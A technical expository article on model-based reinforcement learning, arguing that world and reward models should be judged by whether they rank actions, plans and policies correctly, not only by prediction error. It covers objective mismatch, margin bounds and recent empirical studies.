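# Judging a learned model by whether it ranks decisions correctly rather than by prediction error

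## How a learned model is used to choose

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent makes a sequence of decisions, its surroundings respond to each one, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. A model-based agent uses a learned model, which is a function fitted to data. A dynamics model, or world model, predicts what will follow an action, and a reward model predicts how good an outcome is. Engineers usually score such a model by its prediction error, the distance between what it predicts and what happens. But the agent often needs the model only to choose between options, and a model that gets every number wrong can still rank the best option first. Judging a model by how well it orders the options can therefore give a different result from judging it by prediction error.

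### States, actions and values

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) defines. At each step the environment is in some state $s$. For a pole balanced on a moving cart, the state is the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rate of turn. The agent takes an action $a$, such as pushing the cart to the left. It receives a reward $r(s,a)$, and the environment moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state.

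The agent cares about the return, the sum of rewards from now on, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$G_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2025) illustrates discounting with $\gamma = 0.99$. A reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the agent has a slight incentive to reach it sooner.

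Two value functions summarise what a policy is worth. $V$ is the expected return from a state, and $Q$ is the expected return from a state when the agent first takes a given action and follows the policy afterwards:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P}[V^\pi(s')]$$

Nobody has to add up infinitely many rewards to find them. The Bellman update takes any guess $V$ and returns a better one by looking a single step ahead:

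$$(\mathcal{B}^\pi V)(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P}[V(s')] \,\big]$$

Repeated updates converge on $V^\pi$. If one takes the maximum over actions instead of the policy's average, they converge on $V^*$, the value of the best possible policy, and each round shrinks the largest remaining error by at least the factor $\gamma$. The corresponding $Q^*$ tells the agent what to do:

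$$\pi^*(s) = \arg\max_a Q^*(s,a)$$

This last rule depends only on which action has the highest value. An agent using $Q^* + 1000$ or $100Q^*$ would choose the same actions as one using $Q^*$.

### From data to a decision

An agent that does not know $P$ can estimate it. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, summarize the method as a loop in which the agent acts in the environment and stores what happened, updates the model, and then updates the policy.

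The stored data are triples of state, action and next state. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, write the fitting step as a search for the model parameters $\theta$ that make the observed next states most likely:

$$\max_\theta \sum_i \log p_\theta(s'_i \mid s_i, a_i)$$

A simpler model outputs one predicted next state and minimises its squared distance from the real one. The two recipes coincide when the likelihood model treats its errors as Gaussian noise of a single fixed size. The control step then searches for the actions that collect the most reward over the next $T$ steps, with the model supplying the future states:

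$$\max_{a_{t:t+T}} \mathbb{E} \sum_{i=t}^{t+T} r(s_i, a_i)$$

Reward appears in the second formula and nowhere in the first, a gap that Lambert and colleagues named objective mismatch.

A fitted model can be used in two main ways, and both Murphy and the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) divide the field this way. In decision-time planning, a planner uses the model before every move. The simplest planner draws random action sequences, predicts the reward of each with the model, and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. The cross-entropy method (CEM) refines this by drawing a batch of sequences from a Gaussian distribution, scoring them with the model, refitting the Gaussian to the top few, and repeating until the batch converges on good sequences. The agent carries out only the first action of the chosen sequence, observes its new state, and plans again.

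The alternative is background planning, in which the model generates imaginary experience and an ordinary learning algorithm trains a policy on it. Dyna, a design from 1990, mixes imaginary experience with real experience. The trained policy chooses actions quickly, whereas a planner has to run a search at every step. But the planner can use a model trained on data without rewards to optimize any reward function supplied later.

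Either way, the cycle of collecting data, fitting the model and using it to choose actions has to be repeated. As the policy or planner improves, it will reach states that the old data did not cover, where the model's predictions may be worthless. Retraining on new data from those states corrects the model, at least in the places the agent now visits.

Why fit the model for accuracy at all, if reward is the aim? The standard justification is a result called the simulation lemma. Write $J(\pi)$ for the true expected return of policy $\pi$ and $\hat{J}(\pi)$ for its return inside the model. In the version that Wei and colleagues quote,

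$$|\hat{J}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \le \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left(\sqrt{\varepsilon_M} + 2\sqrt{\varepsilon_\pi}\right)$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $\varepsilon_M$ bounds the model's average error on the data (as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, the quantity that likelihood training reduces), and $\varepsilon_\pi$ bounds how far $\pi$ has drifted from the policy that gathered the data. Make both small and the model will value the policy almost correctly. If it does that for every candidate, it will also rank them correctly, apart from near ties.

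In practice the lemma guarantees very little, because the constant in its bound is so large. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards of at most 1, no policy can earn more than 100. To keep the first term of the bound to one point of return, $\varepsilon_M$ must be about five billionths, and a neural network trained on a complicated environment cannot be relied on to reach that accuracy. The lemma also does not establish whether a model with large errors ranks decisions well or badly.

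### Actions, plans and policies

An option can be a single action, a sequence of actions or a whole policy, depending on how the agent uses the model. A model that ranks options well at one of these levels may rank them poorly at another.

Two measures recur at all of them. Regret is the true value of the best option minus the true value of the option chosen. Spearman rank correlation is the ordinary correlation coefficient computed on ranks instead of values, which *MA-WAM* (2026), a paper on planning for several agents at once, writes as

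$$\rho = \mathrm{corr}\big(\mathrm{rank}(G), \mathrm{rank}(\hat{G})\big)$$

with $G$ the realised returns and $\hat{G}$ the predicted ones. It is $+1$ when the two orders match, $-1$ when one reverses the other, and around 0 when they have nothing to do with each other. Spearman takes in every position in the list, while regret depends only on the option that came out on top.

To choose a single action, the agent compares $\hat{Q}(s,a)$ across the actions available in its current state. A model that ranks the truly best action first in every state yields an optimal policy, even if its value estimates are inaccurate. Reward models for language models also fit this case if one treats the prompt as the state and a complete answer as the action.

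Planners such as CEM choose among action sequences. In *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tested how well a model ranks such sequences. Their model compresses camera images into vectors and scores a plan by the distance between the predicted final vector and the vector of a goal image. For each of 30 pairs of start and goal, they drew 64 candidate plans, scored them with the model, ran them in the simulator, and correlated the two rankings. On a block-pushing task, the baseline model's average Spearman correlation was 0.28, and its planner succeeded in 49% of episodes. On a navigation task, the correlation was 0.55 and the success rate was 98%. A planner that pools its best candidates and replans as it goes seems able to succeed with a ranking that is far from perfect, though how much error it can tolerate surely depends on the task.

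*Relational Learning as World Modeling* (2026) reports a similar test, again with pools of 64 sequences, on TabWM, a model that learns from a small number of observed executions. After learning from 64 executions, its imagined ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.62 with the real one. A control that always predicted no change in the state scored 0.35, because the costs of the actions alone partly sort the sequences. A middling correlation is therefore hard to interpret without such a baseline. Regret, as a share of the spread of returns in the pool, fell from 0.30 with four executions to 0.21 with 16, then barely changed with more.

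The third level is the whole policy. Someone has trained several controllers, or saved one at several stages of training, and wants to know which to deploy without trying them all for real. The quantity to rank is $J(\pi)$. Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, trained 45 policies for each of two simulated bodies, a running cheetah and a walker, and ran every policy 128 times inside a frozen world model. The walker policies' true returns ranged from 24 to 171, but the predicted returns ranged from 25 to 137, which greatly underestimated the top of the range. Choosing the policy with the highest predicted return still gave a normalised regret of only 0.069 for the walker and 0.0004 for the cheetah. In *PrimeSim* (2026), a video world model ranked eight robot policies in exactly the same order as a conventional simulator, with success rates that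 were off by 2.8 percentage points on average.

A model that ranks eight policies correctly can be trusted for choosing among those eight, but it may still misjudge individual actions in states that none of them reaches. A planner searching freely through the same model could be led to those actions. A model can also be right about most actions and still rank two policies in the wrong order, if its few mistakes fall in states that one of them visits often.

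### Three actions, two models

A model's prediction error does not determine whether it ranks actions correctly. For example, suppose an agent can use either of two models to choose among three actions, whose true values are 10, 9 and 2.

| | True value | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 10 | 9.4 | 15 |
| Action 2 | 9 | 9.6 | 12 |
| Action 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Summed squared error | | 0.72 | 38 |
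| Action chosen | | 2 | 1 |
| Regret | | 1 | 0 |
| Spearman correlation | | 0.5 | 1 |

Model A's squared error is more than fifty times smaller than model B's, and none of its estimates is off by more than 0.6. But its two errors point in opposite directions and fall on the two actions closest in true value. Together they add up to 1.2, which exceeds the true difference of 1, so the agent takes action 2 and loses a point. Model B overestimates every action, the best one most of all, but its errors spread the values out without changing their order.

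Model B ranks the actions correctly, but it can still lead to a worse decision than model A. Suppose the agent may also decline to act, and that it must give up 11 to act. None of the actions is worth that much. Model A's highest estimate is 9.6, so the agent correctly declines. Model B's highest estimate is 15, so the agent gives up 11 for something worth 10. The decision depends on how the estimate compares with 11, as well as on the order of the actions.

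When outcomes are random, a model can also rank every state correctly and still misrank the actions that lead to them. Suppose the three values now belong to three states, and one step earlier the agent chooses between a sure route to the second state and a gamble that leads to the first with probability 0.85 and to the third with probability 0.15. Ignoring discounting and any reward along the way, the gamble is truly worth 8.8, slightly less than the sure route's 9. Model B's values give 13.35 for the gamble and 12 for the sure route, so the agent wrongly gambles. Model A's values give 8.29 and 9.6, so the agent correctly takes the sure route. The Bellman update averages over next states in the same way, so it can produce the same error.

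Checking whether a model ranks decisions correctly is harder than checking its prediction error. Prediction error can be measured with only a record of what happened, while measuring regret requires knowing what the rejected options would have brought. A simulator can show this by running every candidate from the same starting point, but a log of past behaviour mostly cannot. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) warns that a model can generate plausible videos and still misrank policies, so convincing predictions are not a substitute for checking the ranking. This leaves the questions of whether a correct ranking is enough, for which uses, and how to check it without trying every option for real.

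## Evidence that lower prediction error does not always bring better decisions

In the three-action example, the model with the smaller errors led to the worse choice. That example was invented, so it cannot show whether this happens with trained models. Lambert and colleagues tested that in their 2020 paper on objective mismatch. In later experiments, researchers deliberately changed where a model made its errors to see which ones affect decisions.

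### Likelihood and reward in 3,400 models

Lambert and colleagues begin with system identification, in which engineers fit a model of a machine before designing a controller for it. Ideally, the engineers choose test signals that drive the machine through its whole range and collect practically unlimited data, so the model is accurate enough everywhere to serve any task. Model-based reinforcement learning also fits a model and then uses it for control, but without these conditions. The agent has to learn from few trials, and most of its data come from trajectories heading towards the goal, so large regions of states and actions stay unexplored. Average error on such data measures the model's accuracy only in the part of the environment that the agent has already seen.

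For their main experiment, they gathered 1,000 models of cartpole, the pole-balancing task, and 2,400 models of half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. All came from PETS, an algorithm that fits neural networks to data and plans with CEM. They recorded each model's average reward over ten trials, and its likelihood on three kinds of data: expert trajectories, trajectories from the learning agent itself, and points spread over the whole space of states and actions. If better prediction always meant better control, likelihood and reward would correlate almost perfectly. Lambert and colleagues found these correlations:

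| | Expert data | Agent's own data | Data from the whole space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 0.59 | 0.34 | −0.06 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.19 |

Even the highest of these, 0.59, means likelihood accounts for only about a third of the variation in reward. The paper describes the relationship as breaking down as the data cover more of the space. Cartpole fits that description, but half-cheetah's correlation is lowest on expert data. Lambert and colleagues link this to a failure in early trials from which the runner cannot recover, which splits the models into two clusters. Cartpole's near-zero correlation is less surprising because a controller that keeps the pole upright never visits most of the space, so errors there cannot affect its reward.

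Training a model longer does not reliably lead to better decisions. In a cartpole experiment, the controller was rerun after every training epoch (one pass through the data). Reward under the probabilistic models peaked and then declined, while error on held-out data was still slowly improving after 500 epochs. Choosing the model with the lowest held-out error would therefore have missed the one that earned the most reward.

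A weak correlation might only mean that both quantities are noisy, so Lambert and colleagues also ran a more direct test. They took a cartpole model that earned a reward of 176, close to the maximum of 180, and altered only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters. They searched for changes that would lower the reward, with a heavy penalty for any drop in likelihood. The search found a model that earned 98 and had a slightly higher likelihood than the original. Along an expert trajectory, the two models produced similar plans except at one moment. This shows that a small change to a good model's parameters can make its decisions much worse without making its predictions worse. It does not show how often ordinary training produces such models, because the search was designed to lower the reward.

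As a first remedy, they gave some data more weight than others in training. A point at distance $d^*$ from the expert's trajectory gets the weight

$$\omega = c\,e^{-d^*}$$

so the model concentrates on the states that a good controller passes through. On cartpole this improved rewards when data were scarce, though with larger datasets the results varied more. Training only on points very close to the expert's path made the controller worse, since it had no accurate predictions to fall back on after a small slip. The obvious drawback is that the method requires the optimal trajectory, which is what the agent is trying to find. Weighting by reward would avoid that, but a model trained this way might know the area around the goal well and the route to it badly.

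### Moving the error while keeping its total fixed

Trained models differ in many ways at once, which makes it hard to say why one plans better than another. In *Not All Errors Matter*, Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) built models so that they could control where the errors occurred. The agent must pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal in an 8-by-8 grid. Twelve numbers describe the state, and six of them matter: the positions of the agent and the key, whether the agent is carrying the key, and whether the door is open. The other six, two arbitrary bits and the coordinates of two distractor objects, affect neither the reward nor the six that matter.

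The experiment used 55 models. Of these, 48 applied the true rules of the grid and then added random noise to every predicted state, so that their error could be chosen. Each combined one of eight noise levels for the relevant numbers with one of six for the irrelevant numbers. The other seven models were trained neural networks. A standard planner used each model to look a few moves ahead, scored the predicted states with the exact $V^*$, took one step and planned again.

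They compared two measures of error. Decision-relevant prediction error (DRPE) averages the squared error over an imagined sequence of $H = 10$ steps, with a weight $w_j$ on each of the twelve numbers:

$$\mathrm{DRPE} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\sum_{j} w_j\,(\hat{s}_{t,j} - s_{t,j})^2\right]$$

The weights sum to 1. Irrelevant numbers have zero weight, and each relevant number's weight reflects how much $V^*$ changes when only that number changes. If all twelve numbers have equal weight, the formula becomes ordinary total error.

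Across the 55 models, planning success had a Spearman correlation of −0.25 with total error and −0.84 with DRPE. (The sign is negative because more error should mean less success.) Within the 48 noise models, the correlations were −0.32 and −0.98. One model with noise only on the irrelevant numbers had a total error of 0.151 and reached the goal in 97% of episodes. Another, with most of its noise on the relevant numbers, had nearly the same total error, 0.152, but reached the goal in 37%. Irrelevant noise could raise the total error to 1.86 without lowering the success rate.

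Which errors matter depends on the task. In a second task on the same grid, a bit that was irrelevant in the first task decides which of two cells is the goal, and the other cell becomes a hazard. Wang and colleagues compared a model with noise on that bit to a model with the same noise on a bit that was still irrelevant. Both succeeded 97% of the time in the original task. In the new task, the model with noise on the deciding bit succeeded 82% of the time, 15 points less than the other model, even though its total error was slightly lower (0.310 against 0.333). Wang and colleagues call this a reversal of the ranking, although the two models were tied in the original task.

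### How far the gridworld result generalises

Much of this result follows from the experiment's design. The planner uses only the six relevant numbers, so noise on the others cannot change its choices, as Wang and colleagues prove. The correlation of −0.25 also depends on the noise levels they chose. Among the eight models with no added irrelevant noise, a model with lower total error never plans less successfully than one with higher total error. The relationship disappears only because the other forty models add noise to numbers the planner ignores. With less of that noise, total error would have looked like a much better guide. The experiment shows that total error can mislead badly, but not how often it does so in practice.

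Neither measure worked on the seven neural networks, which are a more realistic test. Both correlated with success at +0.43, when a useful error measure should correlate negatively. Seven models are too few to conclude much, however. The network with the lowest DRPE reached the goal in 4% of episodes. Its training had left out the irrelevant numbers, and its predicted states soon drifted away from the training data. A number that is irrelevant to the task may still matter as an input to the network.

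Outside a gridworld, researchers also have to find out which parts of the state are relevant. Wang and colleagues tried to estimate the weights by learning a value function from exploratory data and checking how much it responded to each number. The estimate put 39% to 42% of the weight on irrelevant numbers, and the resulting DRPE predicted success no better than total error did. Its correlation with success was −0.24. Marking each number as relevant or irrelevant worked as well as using precise weights, but wrongly marking even one irrelevant bit as relevant weakened the correlation from −0.98 to −0.45.

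Evidence from ordinary training therefore counts for more. Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, continued training a published world model that predicts a compressed version of the next camera image. On a block-pushing task, the first extra epoch cut one-step error by 32% and raised planning success from 90.0% to 94.4%. Four more epochs cut the remaining error by 11%, but success stayed flat. Error and success had a correlation of −0.01 across 15 checkpoints, one from each of the five epochs in three training runs. On a navigation task, a 93% reduction in error brought no detectable gain in success. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, found on the same navigation task that prediction error ranked three checkpoints correctly for nearby goals but not for distant ones.

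A ceiling on success does not fully explain the flat stretch, because success also stopped rising in regions with sparse training data, where it started at 80%. But noise could have hidden a small benefit from the later epochs, since the unmodified block-pushing model scored anywhere from 84% to 96% depending on the planner's random seed. Reducing the large early error did improve the planner, but using small differences in error to choose between models that were already good failed.

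*Relational Learning as World Modeling* shows a similar pattern, with more observed executions in place of more training. Between 16 and 64 executions, TabWM's F1 score for predicting the exact changes that an action makes to a database rose from 0.52 to 0.69 on a separate set of test worlds. (F1 is 1 when the model predicts every real change and no others.) But the regret of its chosen plan hardly changed after 16 executions, and its ranking of all the plans improved only slightly. Ranking the same plans with the true simulator gave about half of TabWM's regret, so better choices were available. The extra accuracy was evidently in details that did not distinguish the best plan from the others.

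### Why prediction and decision quality come apart

At least five causes can produce the mismatch, and several may operate at once. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) instead sorts failures by whether they arise in the representation, the dynamics or the decision.

Limited capacity is the simplest cause. A network that is too small or has the wrong form cannot fit everything, however much data it has. Likelihood training then minimizes average error, which may leave large errors where the decision depends on accuracy. Wei and colleagues describe a method that weights errors by their effect on the value function. With large networks, it found solutions similar to those of likelihood training, but it did better than likelihood training when its designers removed layers or added distracting variables. This fits the capacity explanation and suggests that a bigger network sometimes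 solves the problem.

A bigger network cannot make up for missing data when the planner considers states outside the dataset. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) proves that the planner's shortfall depends on the largest gap between predicted and true cost among the plans it considers. Average error can fall while that gap stays the same. Cheung and He found that success on block pushing was 18 points lower in the sparsest regions of the data than in the densest, although the uncertainty was wide. Success in the sparse regions did not measurably improve when they resampled the data, which showed the model the existing examples from those regions more often.

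A dataset can also cover most situations well but contain few examples of an event the task depends on. Wang and colleagues trained a network on 12,000 random moves, in which the agent rarely picked up the key. Its average error on whether the agent was carrying the key was 0.070, slightly lower than the 0.080 of a network trained on more balanced data. But at the moment of pickup it predicted 0.19, and any value below 0.5 counts as not carrying. The door therefore never opened in the network's predictions, every plan looked equally bad, and the agent never reached the goal. The best of the seven networks was trained on a different dataset, with extra weight on pickups and door openings. It succeeded 79% of the time, against 75% with equal weights, a difference well within the noise.

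A planner feeds the model's predictions back into the model, so a small error at one step becomes part of the input at the next. These errors compound, and after many steps the predicted state may be one that could never occur. One-step error does not measure this compounding. When Lambert and colleagues computed likelihood on whole trajectories instead of shuffled single steps, the correlation between likelihood and reward rose slightly.

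Compounding errors do not explain every planning failure. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), a planner that saw only the first observation and then worked from its own predictions succeeded in 23% of episodes. Letting it observe the real outcome after every step, which stops errors from accumulating across the episode, raised success only to 30%. Letting it imagine 30 steps ahead instead of five, still without feedback, raised success to 36%. Compounding therefore cannot have been the main obstacle there. A five-step imagined path was too short to compare with a distant target.

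Model exploitation comes from searching for the plan or policy that the model rates highest. *RENEW* (2026) describes how a policy optimised inside an imperfect model can find transitions that the model gets wrong and earn high imagined returns that it does not get in the real environment. A wider search can make this worse even if the model stays the same. Suppose 64 plans are equally good and the model's estimate of each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The plan with the highest estimate will be overrated by about 2.3 on average, and with 1,000 plans by about 3.2. If some of the plans are bad, a wider search has more chances to find a bad one that the model overrates. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that even an accurate model can reverse the true order of policies.

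How much damage exploitation does in practice is less clear. *When More Planning Hurts* (2026) reports two cases in which extra planning lowered the predicted cost but the task failed. In one, the plan succeeded after four updates, with a predicted cost of 19.7, but failed after eight, with a predicted cost of 10.3. The paper lists inaccurate dynamics as one of several possible explanations. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual returns when swinging up a jointed pendulum, probably because its planner looked only a short way ahead and replanned at every step.

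### Four families of remedy

Wei and colleagues reviewed 46 papers that try to match a model's training more closely to its use, and sorted the methods into four families.

Distribution correction keeps the goal of accurate prediction but changes which data count most. Most of these methods maximise a weighted likelihood:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s') \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\, w(s,a,s') \log p_\theta(s' \mid s,a) \,\big]$$

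where $\mathcal{D}$ is the stored data. The weight $w$ is larger for transitions that the current policy is likely to encounter, and it changes as the policy changes. This resembles the re-weighting that Lambert and colleagues tried on cartpole, with the advantage that nobody has to know the optimal trajectory beforehand. It mainly addresses mismatched data, and the weights themselves can be hard to estimate.

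Control as inference assumes that the agent has already succeeded and infers which actions and transitions would explain the success. This allows the model and the policy to be trained together on a single objective. In one such algorithm, Mismatched-No-More, that objective rewards the policy for high returns and penalises it for relying on transitions that are more likely in the model than in reality. A classifier trained to tell real transitions from imagined ones estimates the difference. The penalty directly discourages the policy from exploiting the model's errors. However, the learned model is deliberately optimistic and tends to predict transitions towards valuable states, so its predictions should not be treated as accurate forecasts.

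Value equivalence, the most common approach in the survey, requires only that the model lead to correct values. The model can ignore anything that does not affect those values, which helps most when its capacity is limited. However, the agent does not know the true values at the start, so it has to train the model on estimates. Early in training, these estimates can be badly wrong, which can make the model's loss explode.

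Differentiable planning trains the model most directly for good decisions. It builds the planner from differentiable operations, so training can calculate how each model parameter affects the quality of the final decision. It then adjusts the parameters to improve the return or the value estimate, with no separate prediction target. One such method matched Dreamer, a well-known world-model agent, on two simulated control tasks with about a tenth of the data. Earlier versions had to estimate each parameter's effect by trial and error and were practical only for small problems.

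## Which model errors change the order of the options

Most of these remedies are meant to make a model accurate where decisions depend on it. When the decision is between two options, a few lines of algebra show which errors can change the choice.

### The margin condition

Let $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ be the true values of two options, with option 1 the better one, and let the margin between them be $\Delta = Q_1 - Q_2$. The model gives them the scores $\hat{Q}_1 = Q_1 + \delta_1$ and $\hat{Q}_2 = Q_2 + \delta_2$, where $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are its errors. The difference between the scores is

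$$\hat{Q}_1 - \hat{Q}_2 = \Delta + (\delta_1 - \delta_2)$$

The scores are in the wrong order only if $\delta_2$ exceeds $\delta_1$ by more than the margin. If no error is larger than $e$ in either direction, $\delta_2 - \delta_1$ is at most $2e$. Two options that are more than $2e$ apart therefore keep their order, which is the margin condition.

The same reasoning limits the loss from a wrong choice. An option can match or outscore the best one only if its true value is within $2e$ of the best. An agent that takes the highest-scoring option therefore has a regret of at most $2e$, however many options there are. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that reaches this limit. Two actions have true rewards of $2\beta$ and 0, and the model scores both at $\beta$. Each score is off by $\beta$, and a planner that breaks the tie the wrong way has a regret of $2\beta$.

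In the earlier example with three actions, model A's largest error was 0.6, so the margin condition guarantees the correct order only for pairs more than 1.2 apart, which excludes the pair of actions 1 and 2. Model B's largest error was 5, and no two actions were more than 10 apart, so the condition doesn't guarantee the order of any pair. Yet model B ranked all three actions correctly. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because it doesn't account for the direction of the errors. Model B's errors were all in the same direction, so they partly cancelled when actions were compared.

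An error that is the same for every option doesn't change their order. A reward model that rates every answer three points too high still ranks the answers correctly. The three points matter only if the agent compares a score with something the model did not score, such as the price of acting in that example.

### Tiny errors that reverse a ranking and huge errors that do not

When two options are nearly tied, even a tiny error can reverse their order. Zhu and colleagues construct a task in which the agent chooses between two actions, each leading to success, worth 1, or failure, worth 0. Suppose the first action succeeds with probability 0.50 and the second with probability 0.49, but the model predicts 0.50 and 0.51, so the agent picks the second action, which is worse. The model's transition error is 0.02, measured by total variation distance, the largest difference between two distributions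 in the probability of any event. The same construction works for any error above zero. It also keeps the regret small, since the agent here gives up only 0.01 in expected value.

Their opposite construction adds an irrelevant bit to the next state. The first action succeeds with probability 0.25 and the second with probability 0.75, and the model predicts both probabilities correctly. The true bit is always 0, but the model always predicts 1. Every next state the model predicts is therefore impossible, and the total variation distance between the predicted and true next-state distributions is 1, the maximum. The model still gives the exact value of every policy, because the bit never affects the reward. This is the extreme case of the irrelevant noise that decision-relevant prediction error leaves out.

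A model can also be reliable for some comparisons and unreliable for others in the same task. Suppose three actions have success probabilities of 0.25, very nearly 0.25, and 0.75. A slightly inaccurate model can reliably rank the third action above the first, but it cannot reliably rank the first two.

### From transition errors to a difference in return

The margin condition assumes a known limit on the error of each score. For whole policies, Zhu and colleagues derive such a limit from errors in the model's rewards and transitions. They consider episodes of $H$ steps without discounting, and compare a candidate policy $\pi_1$ with a reference policy $\pi_0$:

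$$J(\pi_1) - J(\pi_0) \;\ge\; \hat{J}(\pi_1) - \hat{J}(\pi_0) - \varepsilon(\pi_1) - \varepsilon(\pi_0)$$

The left side is the true advantage of the candidate. The first two terms on the right are the advantage that the model predicts, and the last two limit how far the model can be wrong about each policy:

$$\varepsilon(\pi) = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \mathbb{E}_{\mu_t^\pi}\Big[\,|r - \hat{r}| + \mathrm{span}(\hat{V}^\pi_{t+1})\,\mathrm{TV}(P, \hat{P})\,\Big]$$

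Here $\mu_t^\pi$ is the distribution of states and actions that the policy reaches at step $t$ in the true environment, so errors at states and actions it never visits do not count. The term $|r - \hat{r}|$ is the error in the immediate reward. $\mathrm{TV}(P, \hat{P})$ is the total variation distance between the true and predicted next-state distributions, or roughly how much probability the model puts in the wrong place. The span is the highest value the model assigns to any next state minus the lowest, which is the most the expected value can change per unit of misplaced probability. If the model assigns every next state the same value, the span is zero and transition errors add nothing.

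The bound is exact for the near tie. The model predicts an advantage of 0.01 for the second action, and the error terms are 0.02 for that action and 0 for the first, so the bound guarantees an advantage of at least −0.01, which is the true figure. In the task with the irrelevant bit, the model correctly predicts the second action's advantage of 0.5, but the bound is useless because each policy has an error term of 1, which lowers the guarantee to −1.5. The bound can be this loose because total variation distance counts every misplaced probability, whether or not it affects value, and the absolute values keep errors from cancelling.

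The bound also weakens quickly as episodes get longer. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the model predicts them exactly, and its transition error is at most $\varepsilon_p$ everywhere, then each policy's error term can be as large as $\tfrac{1}{2}H(H-1)\varepsilon_p$. With an error of 0.01 and 10 steps, the predicted returns of two policies must differ by more than 0.9 for the bound to guarantee that their order is correct. With 100 steps, they must differ by more than 99, and the maximum possible return is 100.

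### Errors shared by all plans and errors in their differences

An error shared by all the scores always cancels when plans are compared, but planners often compute scores from predicted states, and an error shared by those states may not cancel. Suppose a planner scores plans by the squared distance between their predicted endpoint and a goal at $(0,0)$, and two plans really end at $(1,0)$ and $(2,0)$. If the model shifts both endpoints by 5 in the second coordinate, the squared distances become 26 and 29, and the first plan still wins. If it shifts both by −3 in the first coordinate, the squared distances become 4 and 1, and the second plan wins. The smaller shift reverses the order because it is along the line through the two endpoints.

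*When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* uses this idea to divide the error of a model that predicts compressed images. From one starting state, the researchers take $K$ candidate plans, with predicted endpoints $\hat{x}_j$ and real endpoints $x_j$. The averages $\hat{m}$ and $m$ are the predicted and real centres, and each plan's offset from the centre is its response, the part of the outcome specific to that plan. The squared error then splits exactly into two parts:

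$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} |\hat{x}_j - x_j|^2 = |\hat{m} - m|^2 + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \big|(\hat{x}_j - \hat{m}) - (x_j - m)\big|^2$$

The model's error has two parts, the centre error, which all the plans share, and the response error. To see which matters for decisions, the researchers replaced either the predicted centre or the predicted responses with the real ones and ranked the plans again. They tested four families of models on four tasks: pushing a block, navigating between two rooms, reaching with a jointed arm and moving a cube. Each task had 256 starting states, with 300 plans for each state. After each replacement, they measured how well the ranking matched the plans' physical distance from the goal, and how close to the goal the 30 top-scoring plans actually ended.

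The centre error made up most of the squared error in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task. In six of those 14, repairing the responses gave both a better ranking and a better top 30 than repairing the centre, although it left more squared error. In the other eight, the comparison was too uncertain to call on at least one of the two measures. In an earlier test on 64 starts with DINO-WM, a model built on pretrained image features, repairing the centre on the reaching task removed 92% of the squared error but raised the rank correlation only from 0.633 to 0.635. Repairing the responses instead removed the other 8% and raised the correlation to 0.836.

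The comparison is slightly uneven because the response repair supplies the real relative outcome of all 300 plans, while the centre repair supplies a single average. The comparison shows which errors affect the ranking, but not which would be easier to fix by training.

Repairing the centre worked better in a separate experiment with another model, LeWorldModel. The researchers averaged the 30 plans chosen after each repair and carried out the averaged plan. Centre repair brought the result closer to the goal on block pushing, and also on arm reaching once they rendered the goal and candidate images in the same way. The other two tasks showed no clear difference. The reason for the disagreement between the two experiments is unknown, because they used different models, starting states and measures of success. The geometry in the example above does not seem to explain the disagreement either,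 since the amount of centre error lying along the differences between plans did not identify the six of the 16 main combinations where response repair was clearly better.

Scoring LeWorldModel's plans on their real endpoints instead of its predicted ones raised the rank correlation from 0.46 to 0.98 on arm reaching and from 0.19 to 0.63 on block pushing. On the cube task, the correlation stayed near zero. Neither repair could help there, because the fault lay in measuring progress by the distance between compressed images, and even perfect prediction would not have produced a useful ranking.

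Training on squared error can also shrink the predicted responses, which brings the predicted outcomes of different plans closer together. If the directions of the predicted and real responses have a cosine of 0.3, squared error is lowest when the predicted responses are 0.3 times as long as the real ones. On block pushing, further training reduced the length of the predicted responses from 0.71 to 0.25 of the real length at the longest horizon, without clearly improving their direction. However, a follow-up on 2,048 new starts found no clear difference in regret between training methods that shrink the responses and methods that do not. Other objectives reduced the response error without a confirmed gain in planning. One cut it by 8% on arm reaching, while the success rate changed by −2.3 percentage points (interval −8.1 to 3.5).

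### Procedures that use only the order, and procedures that also use magnitudes

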